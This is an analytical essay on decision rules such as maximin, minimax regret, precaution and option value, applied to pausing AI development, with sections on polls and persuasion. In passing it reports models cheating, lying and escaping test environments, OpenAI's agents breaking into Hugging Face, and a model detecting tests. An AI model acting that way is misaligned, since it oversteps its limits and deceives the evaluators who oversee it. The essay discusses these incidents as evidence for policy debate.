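The best-known rule for deciding without reliable probabilities is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two offers. With the first, you either get $100 or get shot, and with the second, you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the odds, most people would take the second.

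Maximin is a poor rule in general. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a choice between one option worth either 7 or 6 and another worth either 15 or 5. Someone using maximin takes the first and gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, therefore thought it suited only situations that meet three conditions. People have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner applied these conditions to environmental policy and added that the threat must be realistic. The table applies them to two AI policies, with the guaranteed minimum on a separate line.

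| Condition | A 90-day wait before using a new model for AI research | A worldwide halt lasting decades |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reliable probabilities | Mostly holds | Mostly holds |
| People lose little that they care about | Roughly holds | Fails for anyone who would die waiting for a cure |
| Going on could end in something unacceptable | Holds | Holds |
| The threat is realistic | Holds | Holds |
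| Caution guarantees an acceptable minimum | Fails, because most of the danger remains | Holds only if every country complies |

Neither policy meets every condition. The 90-day wait does little harm but doesn't guarantee survival. The long halt might, but it would take away things people care about a great deal. Strictly applied, maximin can't even favour the 90-day wait over full speed, since the worst outcome of both is extinction.

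Sunstein uses a looser version. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one course has a much worse worst outcome than the other, the possible gains don't differ hugely, and following the rule doesn't cause extremely large losses. Regulators can often judge whether these conditions hold without knowing probabilities. He warns that eliminating the worst outcomes of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, which counts against a ban. But he concludes that strong protective measures against a catastrophe of unknown probability are reasonable if waiting for more information before regulating would be imprudent.

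He also imagines a society facing a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it spent heavily on preventing even one of them, it might have nothing left for lesser dangers with a 90% chance of happening. Someone who uses maximin to argue against AI has to explain why it should apply to AI and not to the other 999 catastrophes.

The asymmetric-stakes argument is closer to another rule, minimax regret. Regret is the difference between what you got and the best you could have got by choosing differently. You pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which is roughly what people do when they call needless delay the smaller mistake. Suppose a successful launch of superintelligence is worth 100, catastrophe is worth −1,000, and waiting lowers the value of success to 95. If people wait and find out the system is dangerous, they never launch it and get 0.

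| | The system is safe | The system is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Launch now** | 100 (no regret) | −1,000 (regret of 1,000) |
| **Wait** | 95 (regret of 5) | 0 (no regret) |

People who want to minimize their largest possible regret should wait, because the largest regret from launching is 1,000 and the largest from waiting is 5. This rule uses only the sizes of the two mistakes, not their probabilities. But it would also have ruled out switching on the Large Hadron Collider, so it needs Gardiner's condition that the threat is realistic.

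The philosopher Catriona McKinnon made a very similar comparison about climate change. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she compared "Unnecessary Expenditure", in which people pay for precautions they didn't need, with "Methane Nightmare", in which they take no precautions and the Earth becomes barely habitable. She argued that we should take the precautions because justice requires us to make the worst-off people, including those in later generations, as well off as possible.

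Her argument works less well for AI, because an unnecessary delay can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. A patient who dies waiting for a cure is about as badly off as someone of the same age who dies in a catastrophe. Delay and catastrophe differ mainly in how many people die and whether there are future generations, and a rule based only on how the worst-off person fares doesn't take the number of deaths into account.

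### Weak and strong precaution

Precautionary principles apply similar reasoning in law and policy. Some are weak. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one excuse for doing nothing but doesn't require any particular measure.

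The Rio principle, applied to AI, is a good answer to anyone who wants proof of danger before governments prepare for a slowdown. It fits the low-regret steps that Fist and Khan recommend. It can't justify a pause by itself, because it only supports "cost-effective" measures, and deciding whether a pause is cost-effective still requires comparing its costs and benefits.

Strong precautionary principles demand more. In 1998, scientists, lawyers and campaigners at the Wingspread conference in the US declared that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that whoever wants to carry out a risky activity should bear the burden of proof. Under such a principle, AI companies would have to show that a more capable model was safe before training it. Nobody knows how to do that for superintelligence,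 so the result would be a pause with no clear end.

Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle, which forbids any action that might cause harm, rules out every option when there are risks on both sides. Continuing to develop AI might kill everyone, but pausing might let a careless rival get ahead, leave people without medicines, or leave the world less able to stop an engineered virus.

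Defenders of precaution, such as the economist Alan Randall, reply that Sunstein has attacked a version of the precautionary principle that few people hold. They say that most versions apply only to severe harms, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. This answers part of the objection, because slower growth and later medicines don't trigger a principle that covers only threats to humanity's survival. But a superintelligence built by a careless rival would still trigger it.

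The same difficulty affects the example above. Suppose there is a third possibility, in which waiting leads to a catastrophe that launching would have prevented. In that case, waiting has a value of −1,000 and launching has a value of 100.

- Under maximin, the two options now tie, because the worst outcome of each is −1,000.
- Under minimax regret, people should launch, because the largest regret from waiting is now 1,100 and the largest from launching is still 1,000.

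Adding one more story, however unlikely, has changed the answer under both rules. To keep the original answer, a supporter of waiting has to say that catastrophe is more likely if we go on than if we wait. That is a judgement about probabilities, even though it doesn't require an exact figure. It is fairly easy to defend for a slowdown that binds everyone, but much harder for one that only careful companies join.

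### Giving priority to the bad prognosis

The philosopher Hans Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, proposed a rule for technologies that could destroy humanity. His rule was that when a hopeful forecast and a frightening one are equally well grounded, we should act on the frightening one, because the stakes are enormous and we know too little to predict the results. The rule covers only well-grounded possibilities of disaster, not "mere fearful fantasies".

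Jonas meant his rule to protect humanity as a whole, which can outlive all its present members. He would probably have rejected Bostrom's comparison with a dying patient, because humanity isn't dying. Someone who cares only about people alive today has less reason to accept Jonas's rule.

Critics complain that giving extra weight to bad news distorts our picture of the world. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, answers by separating what we should believe from what we should do. People buy fire insurance without believing their house will burn down. He also describes a doctor choosing between two drugs for a patient's acne. One brings some relief, and the other has a 90% chance of curing the acne and a 10% chance of killing the patient. The doctor should prescribe the weaker drug, even though she believes the stronger one would probably give the better result.

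The acne example shows why a slowdown can be right even if AI will probably turn out well. But it depends on acne being a minor complaint, whereas Bostrom's patient is dying.

Jonas expected people to mock failed prophets of doom and thought this unfair. According to the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, he wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". A warning that people act on may look foolish afterwards because it worked, and it then looks the same as a warning that was wrong from the start.

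People have also applied worst-case rules to some doubtful targets. Jonas counted nuclear reactors among the apocalyptic threats. The philosopher Jon Elster used maximin against nuclear power, and Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for precaution. Sunstein remarks that the crop and nuclear examples now look badly out of date. Giving up reactors probably led to many deaths from coal smoke.

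Rendall would therefore restrict Jonas's rule to a few dangers whose causes we understand well enough to say which choice is more dangerous. He gives climate change and nuclear war as examples. AI is a less certain case than either. Researchers have watched models cheat, lie and break out of their test environments, and they have plausible explanations of why training produces this behaviour. But they can't yet trace a path from this behaviour to extinction as climate scientists can trace warming back to carbon dioxide.

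### What waiting could reveal

Option value gives a reason to delay that doesn't depend on pessimism. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible step should meet a higher standard if people will know more later. Arrow and Fisher wrote about building on natural areas that could not be restored afterward. An owner who waits a year can still build, but if he builds now, he can't undo it when he learns that the land was more valuable wild. So waiting has some value even to someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

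The earlier figures show how much this can matter for AI. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2%. Launching now is worth 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 78. If waiting reveals for certain whether the system is dangerous, and people don't launch a dangerous one, waiting is worth 0.98 × 95 = 93.1. If waiting reveals nothing and people launch anyway, waiting is worth 93.1 − 20 = 73.1, less than launching now.

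If the risk exceeds about 0.5% and waiting would reveal everything, waiting is better than launching. In reality people would learn something but not everything, so the last column gives the smallest chance of discovering a dangerous system in time that would make waiting worthwhile.

| Risk of catastrophe | Launch now | Wait and learn everything | Wait and learn nothing | Chance of discovery needed |
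|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 94.5 | 94.5 | 89.5 | 99.5% |
| 1% | 89 | 94.1 | 84.1 | 49.5% |
| 2% | 78 | 93.1 | 73.1 | 24.5% |
| 5% | 45 | 90.3 | 40.3 | 9.5% |

A 5% risk justifies this delay even if the tests would catch only one dangerous system in ten. At a 1% risk, they have to catch about half. The table assumes that no safe system fails the tests. If a tenth of safe systems failed and people abandoned them permanently, the tests would have to catch about 71% of dangerous systems at a 2% risk, instead of 24.5%.

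Tests also help only if the company is willing to cancel a launch after bad results. If there is only an even chance that it will, then at a 2% risk its tests have to catch about 49% of dangerous systems. OpenAI did cancel a release in October after its tests found faults, but only an ordinary product was at stake.

Competition can remove a company's reason to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to study rivals who would all suffer equally in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. Suppose a company expects that if it doesn't launch today, an equally dangerous rival will launch next month. Waiting then changes who wins but hardly changes the risk, so the possibility of catastrophe no longer affects when the company launches. The option value of waiting is therefore a good reason for governments to make everyone wait, but it may not persuade any individual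 company to do so.

It also matters whether people learn by waiting or only by building. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) treat these as separate sources of knowledge. Some side effects appear only after enough time has passed, and others only in a more powerful system. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they wrote that the 2023 call for a pause was premature, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and building them had taught us a great deal.

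They recommend a speed limit that regulators adjust as evidence comes in. A company that privately learns of a danger can go slower than the limit, but no company can exceed it. They prove that this policy gives society the best guaranteed result when regulators don't know what the company has learned or how willing it is to take risks. But regulators still need a probability, because they set the limit using their own estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful.

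Planning for the worst case also requires estimates. In Gan's model, a regulator can't promise both low risk and a short delay without assuming that safety research is productive enough.

### Adopting a new technology slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that brings faster growth but might prove disastrous. In their example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology when it arrives can't switch back to the old one. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming. By their formula, it falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 such years and about 3% after 40.

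In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is to start with the industries where misuse would do least harm and add others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. The more promising technology should spread more slowly because, by assumption, greater capability also makes misuse more damaging, and because a short delay matters less when so much growth lies ahead.

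This result is the opposite of the earlier one, that people who expect more from AI should demand a larger risk reduction before accepting a delay. The main difference is that the single household in Acemoglu and Lensman's model lives forever. A delay only means it gets richer later, so the model leaves out patients who die waiting for a cure.

Their model is better support for restricting where people use AI than for a pause in training. They suggest, for example, keeping a new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a good record elsewhere, whereas a training pause would still let people use existing models everywhere. The disasters they have in mind, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, are also ones that society survives and learns from. They assume that this learning takes only time, however few industries use the technology, though they acknowledge that early experiments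 may be worthwhile if people learn mainly by using it.

### Whether this is Pascal's mugging

Critics sometimes call arguments like this one Pascal's mugging. In a dialogue that Bostrom published in 2009, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a fortune the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a minute chance that he is honest seems to justify handing over the wallet. Anyone who will act on a tiny probability if the stakes are large enough can be exploited in the same way.

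Pascal's own argument, that we should try to believe in God because heaven is infinitely good, has a related flaw. Rendall explains that almost anything we do has some chance of ending in heaven, so almost every choice has infinite expected value. If extinction were infinitely bad, pausing and continuing AI development would both have infinitely bad expected value, because either might lead to extinction. Extinction is a vast but finite loss, however, so its probability under each choice still matters.

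The probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are also much larger than those in a mugging. Rendall's homeowner thinks there is a 60% chance that her yearly fire risk is 1 in 10,000 and a 40% chance that it is 1 in 1,000, which averages to 0.046%. With $500,000 at stake, insurance is worth about $230 a year to her, so she should buy it for $200. The median AI researcher's estimate of 10% is roughly 200 times her risk. Even the 0.4% that superforecasters gave for extinction is almost nine times as large. If insuring a house is sensible, acting on a risk of several per cent can't be a mistake merely because the probability is small.

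But the homeowner's figures come from records of past fires, and nobody has such records for AI. A mugger's victim could also assign a 5% probability to the mugger's threat. So the reply works only if there are independent reasons to take the danger seriously. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that scholars of precaution seem to agree at least that the threat must be a realistic possibility. Leading developers' failures to control their own models are evidence that the threat from AI meets this condition, and the mugger has no similar evidence.

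A supporter's argument can still become a Pascal's mugging even if the chance of catastrophe is 10%, because a particular measure might lower that chance by only a billionth of a percentage point. If she defends the measure by appealing to trillions of future people, she is again relying on a tiny probability and huge stakes. She can test her argument by counting only the 8.2 billion people alive today. A one-year delay would then have to lower the risk of extinction by between 0.02 and 0.7 percentage points to be justified, which is small but not absurdly so.

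### Whether a slight lean is enough

Matthew Barnett objects that a case for delay can be too fragile to act on. Suppose someone thinks there is a 51% chance that delay would improve the distant future and a 49% chance that it would make it worse. With so much at stake, even this small difference seems to justify a worldwide pause. But one new argument could reverse the two figures, and by the same reasoning the world should then develop AI at full speed. Barnett thinks people who decided this way would constantly change course.

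He also sees no reason to make delay the default, since delay might entrench human values that are worse than the values AIs would have. He would rather decide by the effects on people alive today, which he thinks we can judge with more confidence.

Barnett is right about the 51% case, but a preference for one option is fragile only if its estimated advantage is small compared with the errors we are likely to make. Suppose a slowdown has a 3% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.5% chance of leading to one. Its supporters would have to have overestimated the first figure by more than a factor of six for the slowdown to do more harm than good. If the chances were 1% and 0.9%, a small mistake could reverse the conclusion.

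His alternative also depends on the probability he hoped to avoid. A catastrophe would kill people alive today, so deciding by their interests still requires some view of how likely it is and how much a delay would help. The benefits they would lose through a delay are uncertain too. Estimates of the deaths from a year's delay differ by a factor of about 50, so a decision to continue at full speed also rests on fragile estimates.

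People can match the measure to the strength of the evidence. Evidence that slightly favors delay can justify a step that does little harm and is easy to reverse, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait. A government needs much stronger reasons before it commits to decades of restrictions, because changing course every time the estimates moved would cause the harm of delay while providing little of the safety.

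## Putting the argument to people who are not experts

A government that wants to restrict AI for years has to justify the restrictions to voters who can't judge whether a pause would make AI safer. Campaigners can win these voters over with a frightening number or a famous name without giving them good reasons. One test of a fair argument is whether voters would still agree after hearing everything the campaigners left out.

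To pass it, he has to say which slowdown he wants and who it would make worse off, and admit that his figure for the risk reduction is a judgement. A layperson can't evaluate an alignment technique, so where possible he should rely on facts she can check. For example, researchers at the leading companies admit they haven't solved alignment, and OpenAI learned of its own agents' break-in from the victim.

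### A risk nobody agreed to

The moral point that needs the least expertise is that a few companies are putting everyone at risk without asking them. People can object to this whether they put the danger at 2% or 20%. The Future of Life Institute made consent a condition in a statement it published in October 2025, which thousands of people have since signed. The statement called for a ban on superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely.

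But people impose small risks on each other all the time. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it. Most of us accept this because the danger is small, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and elected governments set the traffic rules and make drivers pay for the harm they do. Superintelligence differs on most of these points. The danger may be large, Congress has set no limit on it, and after an extinction nobody would be left to compensate. The objection still needs some evidence that the danger is real. Otherwise it would apply equally to the Large Hadron Collider, which physicists ran without asking the world's permission.

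Opponents reply that a delay also imposes deaths on people who didn't agree to it. A woman with a cancer that better AI would have cured has not consented to a pause. If every affected person had to agree, both pausing and continuing would be forbidden, but one of them has to happen.

Supporters can answer that killing people is worse than failing to save them. This is partly persuasive, but a government that imposed a pause would do more than fail to help, because it would stop willing companies from making something patients want. A closer comparison is a dying patient who asks for an experimental drug whose fumes might kill everyone in the hospital. She has a strong claim to risk her own life, but a much weaker claim to risk the lives of others. The other patients still owe her an explanation, and they shouldn't make her wait longer than necessary.

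So the consent argument supports letting the public decide more than it supports any particular decision, since voters could choose not to slow down. American voters also can't consent for people in India or Nigeria, who would die in the same catastrophe, or wait longer for the same medicines if AI were delayed. Nobody knows how to hold a worldwide vote, so a treaty between governments is probably the nearest practical substitute.

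### What the usual analogies leave out

The technology critic Tristan Harris asks whether you would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of killing everyone on board. Nearly everyone says no, because they can stay safely on the ground. The analogy relies on that unstated safe option, which an AI slowdown doesn't offer. People would still die of old age and disease during a slowdown, and a careless rival might expose them to the dangers of AI anyway.

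The analogy also leaves out the destination. Few people would accept a 10% risk of dying for a holiday, but more might accept it to reach a place without poverty or disease. Comparing the researchers to engineers is also misleading, because most of those behind the 10% figure didn't build the most advanced models.

A fairer version would put the passengers on an island where people keep dying of a treatable illness. The plane can leave today or after a month of inspections, and another airline may force everyone onto its own plane in the meantime. Whether to wait then depends on what the inspectors could find and fix in a month. This version also keeps the original's accurate premise that everybody has to board.

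The Russian roulette analogy leaves out any benefit. The player aims at his own head and gains nothing by pulling the trigger, so any risk is foolish. Comparing AI to roulette therefore assumes that advanced AI has nothing to offer, which few supporters of a pause believe. The analogy is better for making the narrower point that surviving one pull doesn't show the gun was empty.

Opponents of delay often prefer the analogy of risky surgery, as Bostrom does. In that analogy, the patient has a fatal disease and can refuse the operation, and the surgeon has usually done it before. For the analogy to match AI, the surgeon would have to operate on all 8.2 billion people at once, including healthy children, using a procedure nobody has tried.

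Rodriguez compares safety checkpoints to a rule that skyscraper builders must prove the building is safe before adding more floors. The comparison assumes that engineers know how to find the cracks. She admits that AI testers often don't know how to find a model's flaws, because about half the time, OpenAI's Astra could detect that it was being tested.

### What people say in polls

About two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February. A September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC put it at 64%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The events of the summer may have changed few minds, though the polls are not strictly comparable because 16% of Pew's respondents said they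 weren't sure.

Other pollsters have asked what people want done about it. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) and the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported public opinion on a pause. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* weighed caution against competition with China. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) compared a ban with two alternatives.

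| Poll | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 30 July–4 August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | Support for a "temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last "until stronger regulations are in place" | 67% for, 16% against |
| Future of Life Institute, 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Support for an "immediate pause" until advanced AI is proven safe | 64% for |
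| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026 | US adults | Whether AI is advancing "too quickly", "too slowly" or "at about the right pace" | 63%, 2% and 19% |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Making it "illegal for the time being" to build more powerful AI, or "no regulation" | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
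| The same poll | The same voters | The same ban, or "regulatory guardrails" | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |
| The same poll | The same voters | Companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans" before "they can demonstrate they can control them" | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | US adults | Whether AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64%, 27% and 8% |

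In the June poll, support for the same ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to guardrails. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that people who chose the ban were mostly rejecting the unregulated option. That seems right, and a campaigner who quotes only the 63% is misleading his audience.

But an opponent who quotes only the 21% is misleading people too. The guardrails option required companies to keep AI from "evading human control", which nobody yet knows how to do for superintelligence, so it offered the safety of a ban without the delay. Since 66% of these voters preferred guardrails to a ban and 82% opposed building smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it, at least 48% held both views. If companies can't show control for a decade, the second view amounts to a ten-year ban on superintelligence.

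Pollsters can also mention support from experts. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter calling for a pause, then asked about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". About 69% supported the pause. YouGov didn't report a version without the introduction, so we can't tell how much the introduction affected support. A question can also make one answer sound silly. In May 2025, 77% of Americans said companies should get AI right even if that took longer, and 23% preferred speed despite mistakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025).

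None of the questions in the table mentions patients who might die waiting for better medicine. In the Future of Life Institute's full report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 83% of respondents called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts. A majority of the same respondents supported a pause, but nobody asked them how many cures they would delay for how much safety.

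People also want things that conflict. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most of 2,051 adults wanted AI to slow down without stopping, and also thought the US must develop it faster than China. A joint slowdown might satisfy both wishes, but a US-only slowdown would not.

Many people also hold these opinions weakly. Lakshya Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 voters in which 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A politician who read only the headline figures would overestimate how many votes supporting a slowdown would win.

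Campaigners sometimes stretch the results further. Only 5% of the Future of Life Institute's respondents wanted advanced AI as quickly as possible. Its president, Max Tegmark, turned this into the claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But that 95% includes undecided respondents and those who would leave development to normal business.

### Which messages persuade people

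Campaigners usually begin with expert opinion, which may be one of their weaker arguments. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal survey of about 570 Americans. They estimated the chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or human disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, then estimated it again. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points, and the argument from expert opinion did worst.

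One reader suggested that some participants may have lowered their estimates because they learned what experts think. Participants were told that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%, but their own average estimate was already 24%. Lowering their estimates for this reason would not be a failure of communication, since people should sometimes become less worried when they learn more.

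In an early round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. The numbers are very small, but they suggest that an asymmetric-stakes argument presented with its counterarguments could persuade fewer people than a one-sided version, a risk that campaigners who care about fairness have to accept.

A real incident seems to persuade people better than a warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August, in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The researchers then replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, and both groups found catastrophic risks more plausible. Engagious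 gives no effect sizes, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time, so we can't say how much of the change was due to the story.

The same groups disbelieved many of the promises about health and wealth in a script that favoured rapid AI development. Their doubt makes a campaigner's job easier, but it also makes it tempting to leave out the downsides of delay.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. In each of 15 questions, people chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about extinction ranked lowest. The results don't show whether any message changed anyone's mind. The study dates from October 2025, before the break-in gave campaigners a real example.

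A longer discussion may have a larger effect. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the Harvard event in March 2026, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. But they had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and the researchers had no comparison group.

None of these studies tests the asymmetric-stakes argument. In a good experiment, researchers would give some people a short version of the argument and others a version that includes the downsides of delay, then ask both groups about the same specific slowdown. They could afterwards tell the first group what the short version had left out and count how many changed their minds, to measure whether that version was fair as well as persuasive.

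### How the argument goes wrong in public

Many people distrust the motives of companies that call for a slowdown. The Irish Times column lists several possible ones: to escape a ruinously expensive race, to form a cartel, to head off outside regulation, or to look important to national security. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position gains if investors think its product is extraordinarily powerful. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, reports that OpenAI postponed the sale in September.

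Many Americans are already suspicious of AI companies' motives. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of American adults said the companies were promoting AI to gain more power for themselves. But 71% said the companies were also trying to make scientific and medical advances, so people can believe in both motives.

Campaigners can avoid much of this by not relying on the companies' word. The break-in is better evidence than Altman's opinion because Hugging Face discovered it independently. Campaigners can also judge each proposal by whether it binds the company proposing it and lets outsiders check compliance. If they own shares in an AI company, they should say so.

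Employees who warn about AI while building it have a harder problem. Pace compares them to staff at a safety company that starts building its own doomsday device because its people are more upstanding than its rival's.

Campaigners can also lose credibility if no disaster follows. Those who put the risk at 10% think disaster is unlikely, but their audience may remember only that they predicted doom. Giving a date makes this worse. Coxon wrote, in a resignation letter quoted by The Irish Times, that AI developers believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If everyone is alive in 2030, opponents will quote the date and leave out the "could". Campaigners can protect their credibility by saying in advance that survival wouldn't prove them wrong, and by making smaller predictions that people can check, such as how often models will escape from tests.

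Fear can also persuade people in place of reasons. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a frightening text about AI raised people's sense of danger most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. A more hopeful text produced the most support for regulation. So a campaigner who wants a pause has an incentive to frighten people, even though their fear is not evidence of whether a pause would work.

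Very occasionally the consequences are violent. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about extinction from AI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The campaign group PauseAI, whose online forum he had used, condemned the attack. One case doesn't show that warnings about extinction cause violence. But a campaigner who tells people that a few executives may kill their children should say clearly that he wants laws and treaties, and that attacks are wrong and would discredit both.

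### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics have long complained that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial called such talk fearmongering and asked people to discuss actual risks instead. The philosopher Huw Price answered in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that we can care about both kinds of risk and should study how they are connected.

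The best evidence supports Price's view, at least for individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and UK. Those who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms.

People can worry about two things at once more easily than a legislature can pass two laws or a foundation can fund two causes with the same money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Critics would have to show that talk of extinction diverted them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the surge of investment in AI than warnings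 about extinction.

Some safety advocates have worried that concerns about jobs and privacy would draw attention away from the risk of extinction. Transformer argues that these concerns could instead bring more people into the movement, and Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children for much the same reason.

Appealing to worries people already have may work, but it can be unfair to them. If a campaigner wants a pause because he fears extinction, but tells parents he wants it because of chatbots, they may support something that does little for their children, since a pause on training leaves today's chatbots in use. He should tell people his main reason and say which measure deals with which problem.

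### Arguing from lesser disasters

People can argue for slowing AI without mentioning extinction. The Irish Times column says that rogue agents taking over large parts of the internet "would surely be bad enough". Many more people already believe in this kind of danger than in extinction. In a recent poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

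The drawback is that the two mistakes become much less unequal. Suppose a cyberattack would do $500 billion of damage, and a year's delay would cut its probability from 20% to 10%, saving $50 billion on average. If better AI would have raised the world's growth rate from 3% to 4%, the same delay would also lose over $1 trillion of output every year. An engineered pandemic that killed 20 million people would be a stronger case. Cutting its probability by ten points would save two million lives on average. That is more than the 620,000 deaths from a year's delay if better AI would prevent 1% of deaths, but fewer than the 6.2 million if it would prevent 10%.

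So lesser disasters are easier to believe in but justify smaller measures. They are a good reason for better containment, outside testing and compulsory incident reports, which need not delay AI much. A campaigner who begins with the risk of a cyberattack and ends by demanding a long pause needs to bring in a larger danger to justify the pause, and should say so when doing it.

### A weak version and a better one

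Here is a weak version of the argument in 100 words.

> Half of AI experts say there is a 10% chance that AI will kill us all. Would you board a plane if half its engineers said it had a 10% chance of crashing? Even the people building AI are begging us to slow down, and so are two-thirds of Americans. A needless pause would lose us a little time, but failing to pause when we should have would lose us everything: our children, our history and every future generation. Nobody asked you whether you wanted to take that risk. There is no good argument for rushing. We must pause AI before it is too late.

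Most of these claims are close to something true, but the expert survey also counted outcomes that people would survive, and the employees' letter asked for the ability to slow down rather than for a slowdown. People who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily want a pause. The phrase "a little time" leaves out the people who would die waiting. The speaker also never says how long the pause would last, whether China would join, or why it would make anyone safer.

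A supporter of a joint one-year pause could say this instead.

> I want the US and China to stop training more capable AI models for one year. You would keep the AI you have now. AI may turn out to be safe. In one large survey, a quarter of researchers put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. Nobody can calculate the true figure, but researchers at the leading companies admit they don't know how to control AI far smarter than we are. In July, OpenAI lost control of its own models during a test and learned of it from the victim. I think a year of safety work would lower the chance of extinction by about one percentage point, which would save 82 million lives on average. That one point is my judgement, and some experts would call it far too high. If better AI would prevent one death in ten, about six million people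 would die because of the delay, many of them old or ill. If AI would end ageing, the number would be closer to 57 million, and my case would be much weaker. I don't want the US to stop alone for a year, because a less careful country might get ahead. Inspectors can't yet check a pause well enough, so governments should pay now to develop better inspections. The pause should end after a year unless legislatures vote to extend it, and I would oppose an extension if we had learned little. If no disaster ever happens, that won't prove the pause was needed.

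This is much longer and probably less stirring, but a listener can disagree with a particular part of it. For example, if she thinks a year's work would lower the risk by only 0.05 percentage points, then by her estimate the pause would save about four million lives on average. That is fewer than the six million lost to the delay, so she should reject the pause.
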